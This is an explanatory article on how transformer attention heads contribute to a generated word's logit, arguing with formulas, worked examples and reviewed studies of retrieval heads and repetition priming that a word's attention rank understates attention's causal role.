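# Why a generated word's own attention rank understates what attention contributed to it

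## How does a language model turn attention into a next word?

When a language model repeats a word from earlier in the text, does low attention to the earlier occurrence show that attention did not cause the model to repeat it?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one piece at a time. It computes a score for every piece it could add, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Attention is the part of this computation that carries information from earlier words to the place where the next word will go. It gives each earlier word a weight between 0 and 1, which anyone with access to the model's internals can inspect. Researchers who want to know where a generated word came from often use a direct attention-rank test, which checks how highly the word's earlier occurrence ranks by that weight. Whether the rank can show where the word came from depends on how the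 model then uses the weights.

### Tokens, positions and the running vector

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller word pieces (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The examples below treat every word as one token. In training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions.

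Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Transformers* (2025) calls it the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer numbers the positions of the tokens in its context from left to right and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a row from a learned table. Vaswani and colleagues also added a vector that encodes the position, because their design had no other source of information about word order.

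The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original decoder and several dozen in many later models. Each layer adds to the vector at every position twice, once from its attention heads and once from a feed-forward network. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running total the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. They take the idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of models.

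The feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one learned matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In one common interpretation, the network is a memory in which the first matrix holds patterns to look for and the second holds vectors to add when a pattern appears.

Attention is the only channel between positions, so an earlier word can affect the model's choice only through attention somewhere in the network. The most recent token is an exception, because the model makes its prediction at that token's own position. The alternative is that the earlier word's presence made no difference, and the model would have favoured that word anyway from what it learned in training. A low weight on the word in one head at one step is fairly weak evidence for this alternative.

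### The attention formula

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer. To update the current position, a head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix, which gives a query, q. It multiplies the vector at each position j, up to and including the current one, by two further matrices, which gives a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The dot product of the query and a key (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) measures how well they match. The softmax function then turns the matches into weights:

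aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here aⱼ is the attention weight on position j, and d is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise make the softmax's gradients extremely small. The exponentials are positive and the denominator is their sum, so the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Later positions get a score of minus infinity and therefore a weight of zero, which prevents the model from using those positions during training.

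This example uses the three-token context "The bees make", with invented numbers and d = 4. The head is updating the position of "make", where its query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

- The key for "The" is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the dot product is 0.
- The key for "bees" is (1, 1, 1, 0), so the dot product is 4.
- The key for "make" is (1, 0, 0, 1), so the dot product is 2.

Dividing by √4 = 2 gives 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which total 11.11. The attention weights are therefore 0.09 on "The", 0.67 on "bees" and 0.24 on "make".

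### Reading and writing

So far the head has only settled how much to take from each position. It now has to produce something to add to the residual stream. For that it multiplies each value vector by a learned output matrix O, giving wⱼ = O vⱼ, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

head output = Σⱼ aⱼ wⱼ

Interpretability researchers divide an attention head into two circuits. The query and key matrices (the QK circuit) determine where the head reads, and the value and output matrices (the OV circuit) determine what it writes. "Reads" and "writes" are shorthand for multiplication and addition. The two circuits have separate parameters, so a head that reads the token "bees" need not write a vector that favours "bees" as the next token.

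*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the gap between attention and contribution with two heads, using made-up numbers rather than measurements. A passage mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the right answer to a question about the passage is "Yuki". Head A puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but the vector it writes barely raises the score of "Yuki". Head B puts a weight of only 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" but raises the score of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention alone would pick Head A, even though Head B contributes more to the answer.

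### How much one position adds to one candidate

After the last layer, the model has a vector x at the current position. It also has a learned output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of u and x is that token's score, called a logit. The model then turns these logits into probabilities.

Since x is a sum, its dot product with u splits into a sum as well. Setting aside a final rescaling step, the logit of a candidate token y is

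logit(y) = u_y · (embedding) + Σ u_y · (head outputs) + Σ u_y · (feed-forward outputs)

where the sums run over all layers. Each head's output is itself a sum over positions, so it splits again. What one head, reading position j, adds to the logit of y is

φⱼ(y) = aⱼ × (u_y · wⱼ)

The formula above gives the per-position contribution. Its first factor is the attention weight, and its second is the projection of the written vector wⱼ onto the candidate's output vector u_y, which can be large, small or negative. Any part of wⱼ at right angles to u_y adds nothing to the candidate's logit, however strongly the head attends. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) splits logits by layer, head and context position in much this way, and Gema and colleagues use the same formula to score heads.

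Suppose "The bees make" could continue with "honey" or "wax". The table applies the formula to the weights calculated above, using invented values for the second factor.

| Position read | Attention weight | u · w for "honey" | Added to "honey" | u · w for "wax" | Added to "wax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| bees | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| make | 0.24 | −0.4 | −0.10 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
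| Whole head | 1.00 | | 1.92 | | 0.91 |

(The contributions use unrounded weights.) Both candidates share one column of attention weights because each position has a single weight but a separate contribution for each candidate. For example, the head's attention to "make" is the same for both candidates, but it counts slightly against "honey" and in favour of "wax".

### What the formula leaves out

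The per-position contribution covers only the direct path, the route by which a head's output reaches the logits without any later layer processing it. The 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues writes out the simplest case, a transformer with a single layer. The attention output A appears twice in the result:

logits = A·U + FFN(A + x)·U + x·U

U is the matrix of all the output vectors, x is the starting vector, and FFN is the feed-forward network. The formula for φ includes only the first term. It leaves out A's effect inside the feed-forward network, which may be larger.

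A head's direct contribution leaves out more of its effect in a model with more layers, because later heads also read the residual stream and can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. Gema and colleagues note that a head's true effect can even have the opposite sign from its direct contribution. They also point out that a head may write something that favours the answer only after a later feed-forward network transforms it, which no linear projection will detect. These errors are worse for earlier heads. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models they studied, 54 layers follow a head in layer 10.

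The final rescaling is a milder problem. Before computing logits, transformers normalise the last vector, which in many current models means dividing it by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned factor. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the logit does not strictly split into independent pieces. Gema and colleagues treat normalisation as roughly a common rescaling of all contributions at a given generation step, which changes their size but not their order. That seems a fair approximation for comparing heads within one generation step, but a poor one for comparing raw sizes across steps.

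After the first layer, the vector at the position of "bees" already contains information from "The", and in a longer text it would combine information from many tokens. A contribution from a position is therefore not quite the same as a contribution from the word at that position.

### From scores to a word

The model converts logits into probabilities with the same softmax function that it uses inside attention, this time over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "honey", "wax" and "noise", with logits of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores 2, 1 and 0 gave the same probabilities earlier, because softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

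A contribution of 1.92 to "honey" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the head added to rival words. In the example, it added 0.91 to the logit for "wax", so it raised "honey" relative to "wax" by about 1.0. Without these contributions, the logits would be nearly equal, at 1.08 for "honey" and 1.09 for "wax". On the direct path, this head therefore accounts for all of the lead "honey" has over "wax".

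The program then chooses a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The attention weights are already fixed by then. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), who use attention to detect unfaithful answers in *AggTruth*, stress that a step's attention map stays the same whichever token the program selects. If the program had drawn "wax", the record would still show 0.67 on "bees". The chosen token can influence attention only from the next step, once it has joined the context. A researcher who looks up how much attention an earlier "honey" received when the model produced "honey" again is therefore adding a link between that weight and that output that the weights alone do not contain.

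### Words that keep company

What a head writes depends on matrices that training has shaped, and the training text has a statistical structure of its own. Some words turn up together far more than others. Co-occurrence is the tendency of two tokens to appear in the same texts more often than chance predicts, and the standard measure of it is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

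P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two words together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and each additional point doubles the ratio of the actual probability to the chance probability.

The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* uses a small table of counts from Wikipedia, limited for simplicity to a handful of words. The table holds 11,716 co-occurrences. "Cherry" appears in 486 of them and "pie" in 512, so the two would occur together about 21 times by chance (486 × 512 / 11,716). The actual count is 442, roughly 21 times the number expected by chance, and the PMI is 4.38. "Information" and "data" occur together far more often, 3,982 times, but both are so common in the table that about 3,730 co-occurrences would be expected by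 chance. Their PMI is only 0.09. For "cherry" and "computer", which occur together only twice, the PMI is −6.7.

Negative PMI values are unreliable without an enormous body of text, so many researchers replace them with zero. High values can also mislead, because PMI favours rare words. If two words each appeared only once in that table, and appeared together, their PMI would be 13.5, about three times that of "cherry" and "pie", even though it is based on a single co-occurrence.

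## What do direct attention-rank tests measure, and what have they found?

Suppose a model writes "pie" in a text that already contains the words "pie" and "cherry". In a direct attention-rank test, attention to "cherry" can only count against "pie", because the attention weights sum to 1. If a head made "pie" more likely by attending to "cherry", the test would give "pie" a poor result.

### The test in symbols

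Let the context be x₁, …, xₙ, let y be the token that the model generates next, and let aⱼ be one head's attention weight on position j at that step. The positions that hold y form the set

P(y) = { j : xⱼ = y }

The researcher also picks a comparison group C, usually all or most of the context. Writing a* for the largest weight on any position in P(y), the rank of y is

rank(y) = 1 + (number of other positions in C with a weight above a*)

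Some versions convert the rank to a percentile, the share of other positions in C that have a lower weight. Others record only whether y ranks first. Instead of using ranks, several studies add up the weights on all positions in P(y) and compare the total with a rival token's total or with what evenly spread attention would give.

If y does not occur in the context, P(y) is empty and the test has no result, which is different from a low rank. For example, a model may continue "The bees make" with "honey" because of "bees", but there is no earlier "honey" to rank. Dropping such steps leaves only those where the model could have copied, so the remaining sample probably overstates how much of the model's writing is copying.

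### Choices that change the result

Many models place a special marker before the first word of the context. In the invented example below, the context is "Fresh honey sells because bees make" and the model writes "honey".

| Position | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
| Fresh | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| honey | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.260 |
| sells | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
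| because | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| bees | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| make | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| **Rank of "honey"** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Rank without the marker** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The same word at the same step ranks first, second or third, depending on the head and on whether the marker is counted. Researchers often leave the marker out because many heads give the first token a large weight, whatever that token is. Averaging is riskier in a real model than in this example. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets of weights at every step, and the average can hide a few heads that attend strongly to the earlier word. Some studies use only the last layer, which leaves out any copying in earlier layers.

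The comparison group varies too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) leaves out the first token, very common words such as "the", and repetitions of words from the question. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which looks for heads that find evidence in a context, instead measures the attention from a question to the passage that answers it, then subtracts the attention that passage gets from an uninformative question. A head that attends equally to the passage whatever the question is therefore scores about zero, even if the passage always ranks first.

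### One set of weights for every candidate

The attention weights at a step are fixed before the program chooses a token, so a word's rank is the same whether or not the program chooses it. A rank therefore cannot explain why the model wrote "honey" rather than "wax".

If models generate top-ranked words more often than low-ranked ones over thousands of steps, then attention rank still predicts output to some degree. That relationship would hold only on average, so any single step could be an exception.

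Matys and colleagues propose describing a token by the attention weights from the next step, which do depend on the program's choice. However, those weights show where the model attends after writing the word, and a head may attend to an earlier copy only because the two tokens match. *HeadMem* (2026) measures this pattern with a duplicate-token score, the attention that a repeated token gives to its earlier occurrence. A head with a high score would attend from the second "honey" back to the first regardless of how the second was generated.

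### The retrieval score

The best-known direct test comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. To find the attention heads that copy information out of long texts, they planted a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and asked the model a question that the needle answers. They also checked that the model could not answer from memory.

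At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying if its most-attended token lies in the needle and is the same as the token that the model is generating. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) writes the matching condition as yₜ = xⱼ with j = argmax(aₜ), where argmax picks out the position with the largest weight. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copied:

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

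Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, g is the set of tokens the head copied, and the bars denote the number of tokens in a set.

Suppose the needle is "bees make honey from nectar" and the model repeats it correctly. One head might behave as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Token generated | Head's most-attended token | Weight | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bees | "bees" in the needle | 0.31 | yes |
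| make | "make" in the needle | 0.22 | yes |
| honey | "bees" in the needle | 0.35 | no |
| from | "from" elsewhere in the text | 0.18 | no |
| nectar | "nectar" in the needle | 0.09 | yes |

The head copied three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6. The score doesn't depend on how large the top weight is, so "nectar" counts with a weight of 0.09. "Honey" would not count even if it had received 0.34, just behind "bees". The third step also counts as a failure, although a head that reads "bees" may well be making "honey" more likely.

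Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each model, using three sets of needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 insertion depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its scores averaged at least 0.1. A head that scored 0.6 in one of every six tests and zero in the rest would just qualify.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads had a score above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. When Wu and colleagues switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads lowered the scores much less. With its top retrieval heads off, one Llama 2 model answered with going to the beach, but the answer given in the needle was eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

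This is good evidence that literal copying depends on a small number of heads that attend to the word they copy. But it is evidence about heads, measured over hundreds of trials in which the right answer was always a copy, so it gives little reason to think that a word with a low rank in ordinary text had no influence. Gema and colleagues also found that the score misses heads that matter when the answer is not a literal copy.

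The retrieval score has proved useful for tracking a whole model. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed an 80-billion-parameter model as it trained on longer texts. Results on three long-text benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.79 with the average score of the model's retrieval heads and 0.74 with the number of retrieval heads. Scores and benchmark results both tended to rise during training, so some correlation would have appeared anyway.

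### Heads that change from step to step

A head's score can vary a lot from step to step, which its average doesn't show. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each head 1 or 0 at every step, using the same two conditions as Wu and colleagues. Their needle was a random string of characters, so the model could only produce it by copying. The table gives their results for five models. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either (the Jaccard index). The percentages are calculated from their counts.

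| Model | Heads that pass at an average step | Heads that ever pass | Overlap with the 20 best heads on average | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 (1.3%) | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 (1.4%) | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 (1.8%) | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 (0.4%) | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
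| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 (0.8%) | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Even when a model was certainly copying, fewer than 2% of its heads ranked the copied token first. A researcher who checked one head at random would almost always have seen a low rank and concluded that the model was not attending to the token it was copying.

The active heads change from step to step, but most of them seem to come from a pool of about 100. Lin and colleagues argue that the heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool, because the overlap for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 0.12 when they extend the fixed list from 20 heads to 100. However, they measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is always low when one list is much longer than the other. With 13 active heads and 100 on the list, the overlap could not exceed 0.13 even if every active head were on the list, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of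 them were. The other four models also come close to their maximum possible overlap.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the momentary heads matter. At each step they ran the model once, noted which heads passed the test, switched those heads off and ran the step again. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as they raised the number of heads switched off to 20. Switching off an equal number of heads from the fixed list did less harm. Some heads on the fixed list began to pass once others were off, but this did not make up for the loss.

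### Do different detectors find the same heads?

Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared two ways of finding retrieval heads, using a needle that contained a random five-character passphrase. One checks whether a head's most-attended position lies in the needle when the model is about to answer. The other feeds the model the correct answer and measures attention from the answer's tokens to the needle.

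The two lists overlapped by 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. These are Jaccard figures, so with lists of equal length the detectors agreed on about 36% and 64% of their heads. A later run on Qwen gave an overlap of only 14%. The number of heads on a list also depends on the threshold and the length of the text. For example, different runs of the first detector found between 81 and 95 heads in OLMo.

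Both lists contain heads that affect accuracy. Switching off the 87 heads that the first detector found in OLMo cut accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random heads did not change it. In Mistral-7B, Bayram removed part of the position information from half of the heads on each list. Accuracy fell by about 0.2 with the first detector's heads and by 1.0 with the second's.

Two detectors sometimes select entirely different heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares the top eight heads from the needle test with eight heads selected for sorting documents by relevance. The two lists share no heads in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Mistral-7B.

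Detectors probably don't pick different heads mainly because of random variation between samples. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), one detector picked 64 heads from each of three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two lists for the same model shared between 50 and 57 heads. Each detector seems to measure something fairly stable, but different detectors measure different things. A claim that a model's retrieval heads did not attend to an earlier word should therefore name the detector.

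### Attention to the answer

Other researchers have applied direct tests to particular words. Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, examined why Gemma 2 9B could finish a short proof that GPT-2, about 80 times smaller, could not. The models were given the premises that sterpuses (an invented category) are transparent and that Wren is a sterpus, and had to prove that Wren is transparent. Both wrote "Wren is", which Gemma continued with "transparent" and GPT-2 with "a sterpus".

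Apart from the first token, "transparent" received the most attention in 13 of Gemma's 16 heads. In GPT-2, "ster", the first piece of "sterpus", received the most attention in 4 of 12 heads. Hsiao and Dutta suggest that how a model allocates attention may be crucial to its reasoning.

The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one proof and two models that differ in size, design and training data. GPT-2's wrong answer also began with "a", so "ster" was not the first token of the error. The paper's main visualisation uses a single head and sums the attention each token receives from all positions, so it does not isolate the step where the models diverged.

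Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts on Large Language Model Outputs*, gave models a question with two options, A and B, where A was correct, then added a sentence in which the user suggests B. They measured attention from the prompt's last token in the last layer, averaged it over heads, and added up the weights on every "A" and every "B".

| Model | Prompt | Attention to A | Attention to B | B divided by A |
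|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | without the hint | 0.0066 | 0.0112 | 1.71 |
| Vicuna | with the hint | 0.0044 | 0.0202 | 4.63 |
| Mistral | without the hint | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | with the hint | 0.0011 | 0.0231 | 20.30 |

The shift towards B is large and matches the wrong answer the hint produced. But the hint itself contains a "(B)", which adds to B's total. If the original prompt had only one "B", a second one with the same weight would double the total, which could explain Vicuna's 1.8-fold rise. Mistral's 32-fold rise is too large for the extra "(B)" to explain by count alone, although it was also near the end of the prompt, where many heads attend more.

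The weights in the table also come from well before the step that produced the answer letter, because Sun and Kok told the models to reason step by step before answering. But they also plotted attention during the response, and attention to B peaked near the end when the prompt included the hint. The figures without the hint are also a reason for caution, because Vicuna attended more to B than to A even then, although A was correct. All of these figures come from an example prompt.

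### Repeated words in base and instruction-tuned models

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, the study closest to this report's question, Ren and Wang (2026) tested whether a word's earlier appearance makes a model more likely to produce it, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. They compared seven base models, trained only to predict text, with eight models trained further to follow instructions.

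One of Ren and Wang's tasks used sentences with many plausible endings, such as "James had to see his doctor about his", where the target was "rash". Each of the 21 target words came up four times, in different sentences, with one, three or seven unrelated sentences in between. From the first appearance to the fourth, the target's log-probability rose by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruction-tuned models. If these are natural logarithms, the target became about 8 to 62 times as likely in base models and about 2 to 6 times as likely in instruction-tuned models.

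They also added up the attention to earlier occurrences of the target, averaged it over the heads in each layer, and divided by what evenly spread attention would give. Most base and instruction-tuned models attended to earlier occurrences more than an even spread would predict. In base models, this attention correlated positively with priming. In instruction-tuned models, the correlation was between -0.12 and 0.12 and not statistically significant.

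The repeated word became more likely in all eight instruction-tuned models, but attention to its earlier occurrences did not predict by how much. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the largest instruction-tuned models gave the earlier occurrences less attention than an even spread would. The 14-billion-parameter version still became about 1.8 times as likely to produce the repeated word, although an attention test would have suggested that the earlier occurrences hardly mattered.

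Ren and Wang then switched off the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted priming. They used a different task, in which the models classified repeated words as living or nonliving, so the repeated word was part of the input and not the model's answer. They measured priming as the gain in the log-probability margin between the right and wrong labels.

| Model | All heads on | Ten selected heads off | Ten random heads off |
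|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3 instruction-tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 instruction-tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

In the base models, attention to the earlier word seems to cause much of the effect. In the instruction-tuned models, the selected heads hardly matter, so something else must cause the remaining priming. Ren and Wang suggest that these models still retrieve the earlier word, but that later processing filters the result.

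The repeated word may not account for all of the gain. The context was empty when each target first appeared, but by its fourth appearance the model had also seen several examples of the task. In a related test with the Llama 3 base model, the margin averaged 0.98 for words at their first appearance. It rose to 4.02 for new words that came after a run of other trials, even though Ren and Wang had just swapped the answer labels, and to 5.02 for words the model had seen before. Most of that improvement came from the surrounding examples, which a test that measures only attention to earlier occurrences of the word would not count.

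## How can attention to one word cause the model to write another?

In Ren and Wang's instruction-tuned models, repeated words became more likely, but attention to their earlier occurrences did not predict by how much. This may be because some heads raised the repeated word's score by attending to other words.

### The argument

The argument has five premises. For a generated token y:

1. What a head adds to the logit of y from position j is its attention weight there multiplied by a projection, u_y · wⱼ.
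2. The projection can be positive even if the token at j is not y, because separate matrices determine where a head reads and what it writes.
3. The logit of y includes these contributions from all positions, so most of what attention adds to y can come from positions that hold other tokens.
4. A head's weights sum to 1, so the more it attends to those other tokens, the less weight is left for an earlier y.
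5. A direct attention-rank test ranks the earlier y by weight and ignores the projections.

It follows that attention can be the main reason a model writes y even when the earlier y ranks low.

The transformer's design allows an attention head to attend to one word and make the model more likely to write another, but whether any head does so depends on training. At least some heads do. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes heads that attend to "car" and raise the score of "vehicle".

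The same argument can be put as a split of the logit into three parts:

logit(y) = S(y) + O(y) + R(y)

- S(y) is the same-token contribution, the sum of aⱼ × (u_y · wⱼ) over all heads and all positions that hold y.
- O(y) is the same sum over all positions that hold other tokens.
- R(y) is the rest, which comes from the starting embedding and the feed-forward networks.

The rank test compares the attention weights in S with those in O. It doesn't use the projections, so it can't measure how large either sum is. R also depends on attention, because the feed-forward networks process the attention heads' output.

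When a model writes a word that is new to the text, S is zero, so everything that attention adds on the direct path belongs to O. Models often do this, and nobody concludes that attention played no part. If attention to "bees" contributes to "honey" when "honey" is new, it would be strange for that contribution to stop just because "honey" had already appeared once.

### A worked example

Suppose the context is "After the doctor left the hospital, the nurse told the patient to call the", and the model writes "doctor". To keep the arithmetic short, a single head supplies the whole logit and R is zero. The numbers are invented. The third column gives the projection, called the gain below, which is how much each unit of attention would add to the logit of "doctor".

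| Position read | Attention weight | Gain for "doctor" | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 0.35 | 6 | 2.10 | 42% |
| hospital | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 25% |
| nurse | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 16% |
| doctor | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 | 16% |
| all other words | 0.12 | 0 | 0.00 | 0% |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | 4.95 | 100% |

The earlier "doctor" ranks fourth in attention and supplies 16% of the logit (shares are rounded). "Nurse" receives two and a half times as much attention but adds the same amount, because its gain is lower.

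Suppose also that all the rival tokens together have a score of 4, meaning that the exponentials of their logits add up to exp(4). The probability of "doctor" is then

exp(4.95) / (exp(4.95) + exp(4)) = 0.72

If the head had taken nothing from the earlier "doctor", the logit for "doctor" would have been 4.15 and the model would still have written the word with probability 0.54. If it had taken nothing from "patient", "hospital" and "nurse", the logit would have been 0.80 and the probability 0.04.

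The rank alone doesn't show how much a word contributes. The earlier "doctor" would still rank fourth if the gains for the other three words were zero and it supplied 100% of what the head adds, or if its own gain were zero and it supplied nothing.

These probabilities come from removing some contributions while leaving all the other weights unchanged. Deleting the words from the text would give different probabilities, because the softmax would redistribute their attention among the remaining words. If "patient", "hospital" and "nurse" were deleted, the weight on "doctor" would rise from 0.08 to 0.40, its contribution would rise to 4.0, and the probability would be 0.50. If "doctor" were deleted instead, the probability would be 0.63. The associated words still matter more, but the gap is much smaller. These figures also assume that the rivals' combined score stays at 4, which is unlikely,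 since "patient" and "hospital" would probably also raise the score of a rival such as "surgeon".

### Three indirect routes

Attention to other words can raise the logit of y in three ways:

- **Association route.** A head reads one token and writes in favour of another, as when attention to "patient" raises the logit of "doctor".
- **Relay route.** An intermediate position takes in information that later layers then read from it, as when the position of "nurse" takes in "hospital" and a later head uses the combination to write "doctor".
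- **Steering route.** Some tokens change where a later head attends, as when "told the patient to call" leads a later head to attend more to the earlier "doctor".

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) found signs of both relay and steering in Qwen3-8B. They gave the model a short prompt containing a name and asked it to repeat the name. In one experiment, they stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but the final position could still attend to it. With two of their five prompt templates, the model then often gave a wrong name or none. In one case it answered "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel".

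The final position's attention to the name had also fallen sharply in the later layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its earlier level, almost all the answers referred to the right person again, which is good evidence of steering, at least for those two templates. In the other three, attention to the name hardly changed. The researchers also found that other words could sometimes store enough information to recover the name, which would be a relay. This happened only with accurate descriptions closely tied to the person, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, and not with "a human".

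Steering and relay both complicate the three-way split. If "patient" steers a later head towards the earlier "doctor", that head's contribution counts towards S, and the rank test gives "doctor" a good result but doesn't measure what "patient" contributed. Relay can hide the influence of the earlier "doctor". If the position of "nurse" has taken in information from "doctor", a later head that reads "nurse" may pass that information on, but its contribution counts towards O. In a real model, some of the 84% that the example assigns to other positions could have started at the earlier "doctor".

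The word "direct" also has two senses in this literature. In "direct attention-rank test", it refers to attention to an earlier occurrence of the same word. In "direct path", it refers to the route from a head to the logits. A last-layer head that attends to "patient" and writes "doctor" makes an indirect contribution in the first sense, but that contribution travels almost entirely by the direct path. A head in layer 2 might make a same-token contribution without using the direct path, by copying the earlier "doctor" in a form that raises the logit only after a later feed-forward network transforms it.

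### When the test is exact, too low or too high

For a single head whose gains are positive on average, the share of its contribution that comes from earlier occurrences of y is

same-token share = A × g_same / (A × g_same + (1 − A) × g_other)

A is the total attention weight on those occurrences. g_same is the attention-weighted average gain at those positions, and g_other is the same average over all other positions. In the example, A is 0.08, g_same is 10 and g_other is 4.51, which gives 16%.

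If the two average gains are equal, the same-token share is A, so attention weights measure it exactly. Gema and colleagues similarly prove that their own score, which is based on logit contributions, reduces to a comparison of attention weights when a head's gain is the same at every position. But this is an odd case. If every position has a gain of 5, the head adds 5 to the logit wherever it attends, so moving its attention from one word to another makes no difference.

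Copying is a more useful case. Gema and colleagues list three conditions under which Wu and colleagues' test for retrieval heads agrees with the logit contributions:

- The head writes the output vector of whatever token it reads.
- The output vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The head puts almost all of its attention on one position.

Under the first two conditions, g_other is zero, so attention to other words adds nothing to y. The third condition ensures that the contribution comes from the top-ranked position. Without it, a pure copying head could put 0.40 of its attention on "patient" and 0.30 on the earlier "doctor" and fail the test, even though everything it added to "doctor" came from the earlier occurrence.

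The second condition seems least likely to hold for related words. If the output vectors of "nurse" and "doctor" point partly in the same direction, a head that only copies "nurse" will also raise the score of "doctor".

When g_other is positive, the weight on the earlier y is too low because it leaves out part of what attention contributed. If g_same is also larger than g_other, the weight understates even the earlier word's own contribution. In the example, "doctor" has 8% of the attention but supplies 16% of the logit.

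Repetition can also lower a word's rank. Positions with identical keys receive identical weights, so with m identical copies, no copy can have a weight above 1/m. If "doctor" appeared five times with a weight of 0.10 each, every copy would rank below a single "patient" at 0.35, although together they would hold half of the attention. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces a model's output back to the texts that induced it, proves more generally that as the number of important tokens with similar internal vectors grows, the maximum weight any of them can reach falls. Adding up the weights on all copies fixes the problem for exact repeats, but not for near-synonyms.

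A word can rank high in attention and contribute little. If "doctor" had a weight of 0.60 and a gain of 0.5, it would add 0.30, while "patient", with a weight of 0.20 and a gain of 6, would add 1.20. "Doctor" would rank first but supply only a fifth of their combined contribution. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this by combining the attention weight with the length and direction of each value vector. It measures what each token adds to the head's overall output rather than to one candidate's logit, but either kind of contribution can be negative. Some heads lower the logit of the token they attend to, so a high attention rank in those heads is misleading.

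### What a low rank leaves open

A low rank for the earlier "doctor" does not show that attention contributed nothing, or that associated words led the model to write "doctor" again. Another head may have copied the earlier "doctor", or its information may have passed through other positions in the text. The feed-forward networks may also have made "doctor" more likely because of what they learned in training, with little influence from any particular word in the context.

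High attention to "patient" would not show that association produced "doctor" either. A head might attend to "patient" to keep track of the grammar and write nothing that favours "doctor". Inferring from the weight on "patient" that association produced "doctor" ignores the gains, as does inferring from the weight on "doctor" that attention did not produce it.

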